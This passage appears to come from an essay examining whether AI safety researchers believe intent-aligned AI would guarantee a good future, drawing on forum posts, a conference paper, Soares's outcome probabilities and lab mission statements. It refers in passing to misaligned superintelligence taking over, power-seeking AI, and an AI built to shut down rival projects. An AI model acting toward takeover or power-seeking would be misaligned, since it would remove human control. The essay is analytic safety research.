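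*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), from the research organisation Forethought, describes the view much more directly. It says "a common view" among people who expect superintelligence is that everything depends on alignment. On this view, if we fail to align AI, humanity permanently loses power, and if we succeed, we use the aligned AI to solve all our other problems. The second half of this view is at least the default claim.

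A 2022 forum post argues that intent alignment shouldn't be the goal at all. According to the post, most technical alignment research assumes, usually without saying so, that solving intent alignment will help people align AI with society later. A 2025 forum post lists three problems that would remain even if developers solved alignment perfectly: races to deploy AI, extreme concentration of power, and the loss of people's economic leverage. It complains that discussions of risk often overlook these problems, but doesn't claim that anybody denies them. A 2023 conference paper, later shared on a forum, cites Nate Soares of MIRI.

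| Text | Who is said to rely on alignment | What "alignment" means | The main reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 post against intent alignment as a goal | Most technical alignment research | AI does what its user intends | Plenty of danger would remain, but there are good reasons to work on intent alignment |
| 2023 conference paper | Nate Soares | One of three targets: task preferences, human values or ideal values | Soares was writing only about ideal objectives |
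| *If we solve alignment, do we die anyway?* (2024) | The author, who was unsure about continuing to help with alignment | AI follows one person's intentions | Humanity might survive if a few governments controlled all the superintelligent systems |
| *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* | People who expect superintelligence | AI pursues its intended target and doesn't take over | Aligned superintelligence could deal with the later problems |
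| 2025 post on problems beyond alignment | People who discuss AI risk | AI tries to do what its creators intend | AI aligned with human values would solve some of these problems |

### Two readers who came close

One reader who commented on the 2025 post did argue for something like the guarantee claim. The post's author worried that people would lose all economic power once AI did every job. The reader answered that if AI is aligned with human values, people don't need economic power, because the AI will use the world's resources for their benefit.

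The author replied that he was thinking of AI that tries to do what its creators intend. He said such a system could work well for its creators without being good for the world. The reader agreed and admitted using "alignment" in two senses in the same comment. The reader now thought that if AI were aligned in the narrower sense, whoever won the race to build it would control the entire economy, and everyone else would depend on the winner's goodwill.

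The same reader had a better argument about races. A company that fails to apply a working alignment method is in as much danger as one that never had a method, so any company that has funded the research has every reason to use it. This is convincing for a company that isn't in a hurry. But suppose applying the method takes six months and a careless rival will release its own system in three. Waiting won't protect the careful company from the rival's system, so it may decide to risk releasing first, before it has finished applying the method.

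The second case comes from a discussion of the economy after powerful AI arrives. A writer asked whether people were sure there was nothing more to say than "a singleton is in charge and everything is utopia", a singleton being one system that controls the world. Someone replied that an unaligned singleton would destroy the world by default, whereas an aligned superintelligence could create a far more utopian future than any human could come up with. This bold claim is about what one all-powerful system *could* do, and a world with only one system in charge has no counterpart to the second haulier.

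Other people are optimistic about intent alignment but pessimistic about the outcome. In another forum discussion, someone proposed a test of how hard intent alignment is. A laboratory would build an AI that shut down every rival project until 2125, otherwise disturbed the world as little as possible, and then shut itself down. One participant doubted that any project could get that far ahead of the others, but thought current methods and their likely successors could handle the alignment part, with about a 5% chance of failure. The same participant mostly agreed that AI would disempower people by default, attributed this to economic competition rather than misaligned intentions, and had "no clue what to do about that".

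### What Soares said would lead to utopia

The 2023 conference paper begins with the assumption that the future will go well by default as long as we develop aligned AI. It cites Soares as an example, saying he posits a 100% chance of utopia if humans succeed in directing superintelligence towards our ideal objectives. The paper acknowledges that this may be right for very strong definitions of alignment.

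Soares's 2022 essay, which Rob Bensinger helped to write, sorts possible futures into seven categories, ranging from "strong utopia", in which people realise at least 95% of the future's potential value, to outcomes about as bad as physics allows. Soares estimated how likely each category was in four scenarios. The 100% figure is for the scenario in which people have solved "all of the problems involved in aiming artificial superintelligence" at what we would ideally want.

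A reader objected that the question was like asking how likely a good outcome is once you have a machine that creates good outcomes. Bensinger largely agreed. He expected most people to agree with the answer, and thought the question was useful mainly as a baseline. He thought anyone who disagreed would probably be using words such as "ideally" or "good" differently.

The paper also calls this utopia "guaranteed", which is slightly too strong. Soares described his probabilities as very rough and unstable. His 100% must be rounded, because he gave the worst category a chance of "~0" in every scenario, which he defined as more than zero but less than half a percent.

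A more serious problem is that Soares's condition demands far more than intent alignment. An intent-aligned system tries to do what its operator wants, whereas Soares's system pursues what *we* would *ideally* want. For that, somebody must already have worked out who "we" are, how to combine our different wishes, and what we would want if we knew more and had thought about it longer. Those are most of the problems that critics say intent alignment leaves unsolved.

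Soares's fourth scenario, "misaligned AI", covers any superintelligence that isn't aligned with what we would ideally want. Read literally, that includes one that faithfully serves a tyrant. The two hauliers' negotiators are likewise intent-aligned, but nobody has aimed them at what both firms, their drivers and the public would want on reflection. So Soares's 100% isn't evidence that he believed the guarantee claim, which is about systems that obey whoever operates them.

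Another reader's answer to Soares's question shows how much the interpretation of the question matters. This reader imagined strongly aligned AI in many hands, with everyone following short-sighted incentives "off a cliff". That possibility roughly halved the reader's odds of a good outcome.

Soares also distinguished an "easy" alignment problem from a "hard" one. The easy problem is to aim an advanced AI at the single task of stopping other people's dangerous AI from spreading. The hard problem is to aim it at anything we like, including goals that are difficult to define. He hadn't heard a more promising way to prevent that spread than using one of the first advanced systems to do it. Humanity could then take as long as it needed to solve the hard problem.

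This plan avoids rivalry among many operators by keeping the technology away from most of them. It still depends on who controls the first system and whether other countries would tolerate it. Soares didn't treat solving the easy problem as enough either, because he wanted the restrictions to last at least until we "get our act together as a species".

His essay contains better evidence of optimism about how people get on with one another. For a scenario in which humans never build superintelligence and never meet hostile aliens, he gave the seven categories odds of 10, 50, 2, 5, 5, 1 and about 0.

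| Outcome without superintelligence or aliens | Odds | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Strong utopia | 10 | 14% |
| Weak utopia | 50 | 68% |
| Pretty good | 2 | 3% |
| No better than "meh", with much conscious experience | 5 | 7% |
| No better than "meh", with little or none | 5 | 7% |
| Weak or strong dystopia | 1 | 1% |

He therefore gave an 82% chance to at least a weak utopia, which he defined as a future full of glorious human civilisations. He wrote that unless somebody else kills us, "we'd probably do fine". But he added that much depends on whether people destroy themselves, or fall under a permanent totalitarian regime, before they learn to prevent either.

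Someone this hopeful about human society might well accept the default claim, but the estimate is for a world without superintelligence, so it excludes the arms races and power grabs that loyal superintelligent systems would make possible. A critic looking for someone who holds the claim would do better to quote this estimate than the 100% figure, but would still have to show that Soares applied it to a world with many powerful AI systems.

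### Leaving the other problems to aligned AI

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* describes the view that we should work on alignment now and leave other problems for later. There is a respectable argument for this. A misaligned superintelligence would take over, so no other preparation would matter, while an aligned one would be much better than we are at solving the remaining problems. This reasoning is sensible for some problems. For example, there is little point in spending years searching for new drugs by hand if AI will soon do the same search in a week.

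The argument fails for problems that arise before superintelligence can help. A small group might use moderately advanced AI to seize a country. That group would then control superintelligence once it exists, so nobody else could ask it to restore the old government. The institutions and treaties that might prevent this can take years to negotiate, and a clever AI adviser can't necessarily speed up elections or retrain officials.

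Some agreements are also possible only while nobody knows who will win. Suppose two countries have an equal chance of winning a race for all the world's newly valuable resources, and each values extra resources less the more it already has. For example, the value of a share might be its square root.

| | Share | Value to a country |
|---|---|---|
| Before the race: agree to split | 50% for certain | 7.1 |
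| Before the race: take the chance | 100% or nothing | 5.0 on average |
| After the race: the winner shares | 50% | 7.1 |
| After the race: the winner keeps everything | 100% | 10.0 |

Before the race, both countries want the agreement, but afterwards the winner doesn't, and an adviser loyal to the winner will say so. The winner's aligned AI therefore can't bring back the lost opportunity. The countries have to make the agreement before the race, and it has to bind the winner, which is very hard to arrange. AI might help with that too, if people ask it early enough.

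This is a strong reply to anyone who would postpone everything except alignment. It doesn't refute the default claim, because people might make such agreements in time, or the winner might be generous.

### The weaker assumption behind most safety research

In *Is Alignment Unsafe?*, Kirk-Giannini writes that, with few exceptions, work on AI safety has assumed that finding a way to align AI with human values would make the world safer on balance. This is much weaker than claiming that alignment is enough, since alignment could make the world safer and still leave some dangers in place.

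Some people dispute even this assumption. The philosopher Inchul Yum argued in 2024 that alignment probably does more harm than good, because it makes powerful AI easier for malicious people to control. He compared good results of aligned language models, such as better cancer detection, with bad ones, such as surveillance and new biological weapons. Kirk-Giannini answered that many of these results will come whether or not anybody solves alignment, so what matters is how much alignment changes the chance of each. He added that Yum had left a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI off the list of bad results, although preventing one is the main reason for working on alignment. But he accepted that there may be a trade-off between preventing misalignment and preventing misuse.

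The 2022 post reached a conclusion similar to Yum's, but for different reasons. It argued that the risk of catastrophe is far greater with intent-aligned AI than with AI aligned to society as a whole, and that people who already have obedient AI will resist giving up that power. If so, research that brings intent-aligned AI closer would be harmful.

His comparison can be correct without supporting that conclusion. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the risk is 60% with unaligned AI, 20% with intent-aligned AI and 2% with AI aligned to society. Intent alignment is ten times as dangerous as the ideal, but it removes two-thirds of the original risk. Suppose he is also right that people will refuse to go further once they have obedient AI. Researchers must then choose between settling for 20% and aiming straight for 2%, with a 60% risk if they fail. Aiming straight for the ideal is better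 only if it has more than about a 69% chance of success. If research on intent alignment itself had only an even chance of working, that threshold would fall to about 34%.

He also claimed that intent alignment would help with the larger problem only if everyone with the AI shared the same intentions. That is too strong, because loyal agents could still help the haulage depot and the hotel reach a deal even though they wanted opposite things.

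A commenter on the post agreed that there is "plenty of x-risk from intent aligned systems", meaning existential risk, and listed surveillance, weapons and coordination failures among the causes. But the commenter thought the post had missed why so many researchers concentrate on intent alignment. Some believe a sufficiently powerful AI trained by present methods couldn't safely pursue *any* goal, because it would end up seeking power. Eliezer Yudkowsky, the founder of MIRI, illustrates this with the task of making two strawberries identical down to their cells without causing anything strange or disruptive. If nobody can get an AI to do that safely, it may be too early to argue about whose values an AI should serve.

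The post's author replied that power-seeking would be at least as big a problem for intent-aligned AI as for AI aligned with society, because individual people would give it less complete and less carefully chosen goals. Even if he was right, his reply supports the commenter's explanation. If both projects depend on solving the same problem, a researcher can sensibly start there without believing it is the only problem.

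### What a survey would have to ask

The same commenter wrote that surveys suggest many people at AI safety organisations see existential risk as spread across many different scenarios. The 2021 *Survey on AI existential risk scenarios* asked researchers about several kinds of catastrophe, including war, misuse and AI systems that seek power. If the commenter's summary is right, the typical safety researcher in 2021 and 2022 didn't hold the view the critics reject, because researchers who worry about war between people with powerful AI can hardly think that obedient AI guarantees safety.

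Questions about different scenarios can still mislead. For example, two researchers might each divide the total risk between misaligned AI and conflicts among people whose AI obeys them.

| | Total risk | Share from misaligned AI | Risk from obedient AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| First researcher | 5% | 60% | 2 points |
| Second researcher | 50% | 80% | 10 points |

The second researcher thinks conflict among people with obedient AI is five times as dangerous as the first does, yet looks more like a believer in alignment because they give misalignment the larger share of the risk. A survey about shares alone can measure how many people accept the risk-share claim. Testing the default claim would require asking respondents how likely a good outcome is if every AI system does what its operator wants.

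The question would also need to include a standard for a good outcome. Someone might give a 95% chance that humanity survives and a 30% chance that ordinary people keep any real power. Without a stated standard, that person could honestly answer yes or no when asked whether aligned AI would probably be enough.

### Why so much work goes into one part

A shortage of researchers on coordination doesn't show that anybody believes aligned AI will take care of it. Those who hire researchers may know how to recruit for work on alignment but have no idea how to recruit for work on coordination.

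The imbalance has several ordinary explanations. The 2023 conference paper points out that companies can easily collect examples of good poems or computer programs, and customers will pay for AI that produces them, but nobody can supply thousands of worked examples of how to "create a just and equitable society". Companies will therefore put more effort into making AI good at tasks, whatever their staff think about the future of society.

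The 2025 post suggests another explanation, which is that AI companies and governments find it awkward to write about risks in which they are the villains. A company can publish research on a model that disobeys its developer without embarrassing itself, but would find it harder to publish a study of how it might use an obedient model to dominate everyone else.

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* accepts that we have to know how to align a superhuman AI with something before the choice of what to align it with can make any difference, but points out that the choice is still important. For example, a country might tell its AI both to obey the constitution and to follow the president's orders, and somebody has to decide in advance what the AI should do when the two conflict.

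Stronger evidence would be a case where a researcher or funder turned down a promising project on coordination because they thought aligned AI would make it unnecessary. Their reasoning would still matter, because expecting AI to do the work better in ten years is a view about timing. Believing that coordination will never be a problem is much closer to the belief that critics are attacking.

### What the laboratories have said

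OpenAI has blurred the meanings of "alignment" as much as anyone. In 2022 it said its alignment research aimed to make artificial general intelligence "aligned with human values and follow human intent". These aims differ when a human intends something harmful. OpenAI's mission, to ensure that such AI benefits all of humanity, is broader than either. Anthropic's stated mission, that powerful AI should help people and society flourish, is similarly broad. Companies can adopt missions like these without a plan to achieve them, so the wording is poor evidence of whether they believe alignment is enough.

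OpenAI did address competition between developers in its 2018 charter. It was concerned that the last stage of building artificial general intelligence (AGI) could become a race without enough time for safety precautions. It promised to stop competing with and start helping any safety-conscious project that shared its values and came close to building AGI first.

The promise suggests that OpenAI thought competition between developers could be harmful. But OpenAI's stated concern was having enough time for safety precautions, which may simply be more technical work on each system. We therefore can't tell from the promise how dangerous OpenAI thought the world would be once that work had succeeded.
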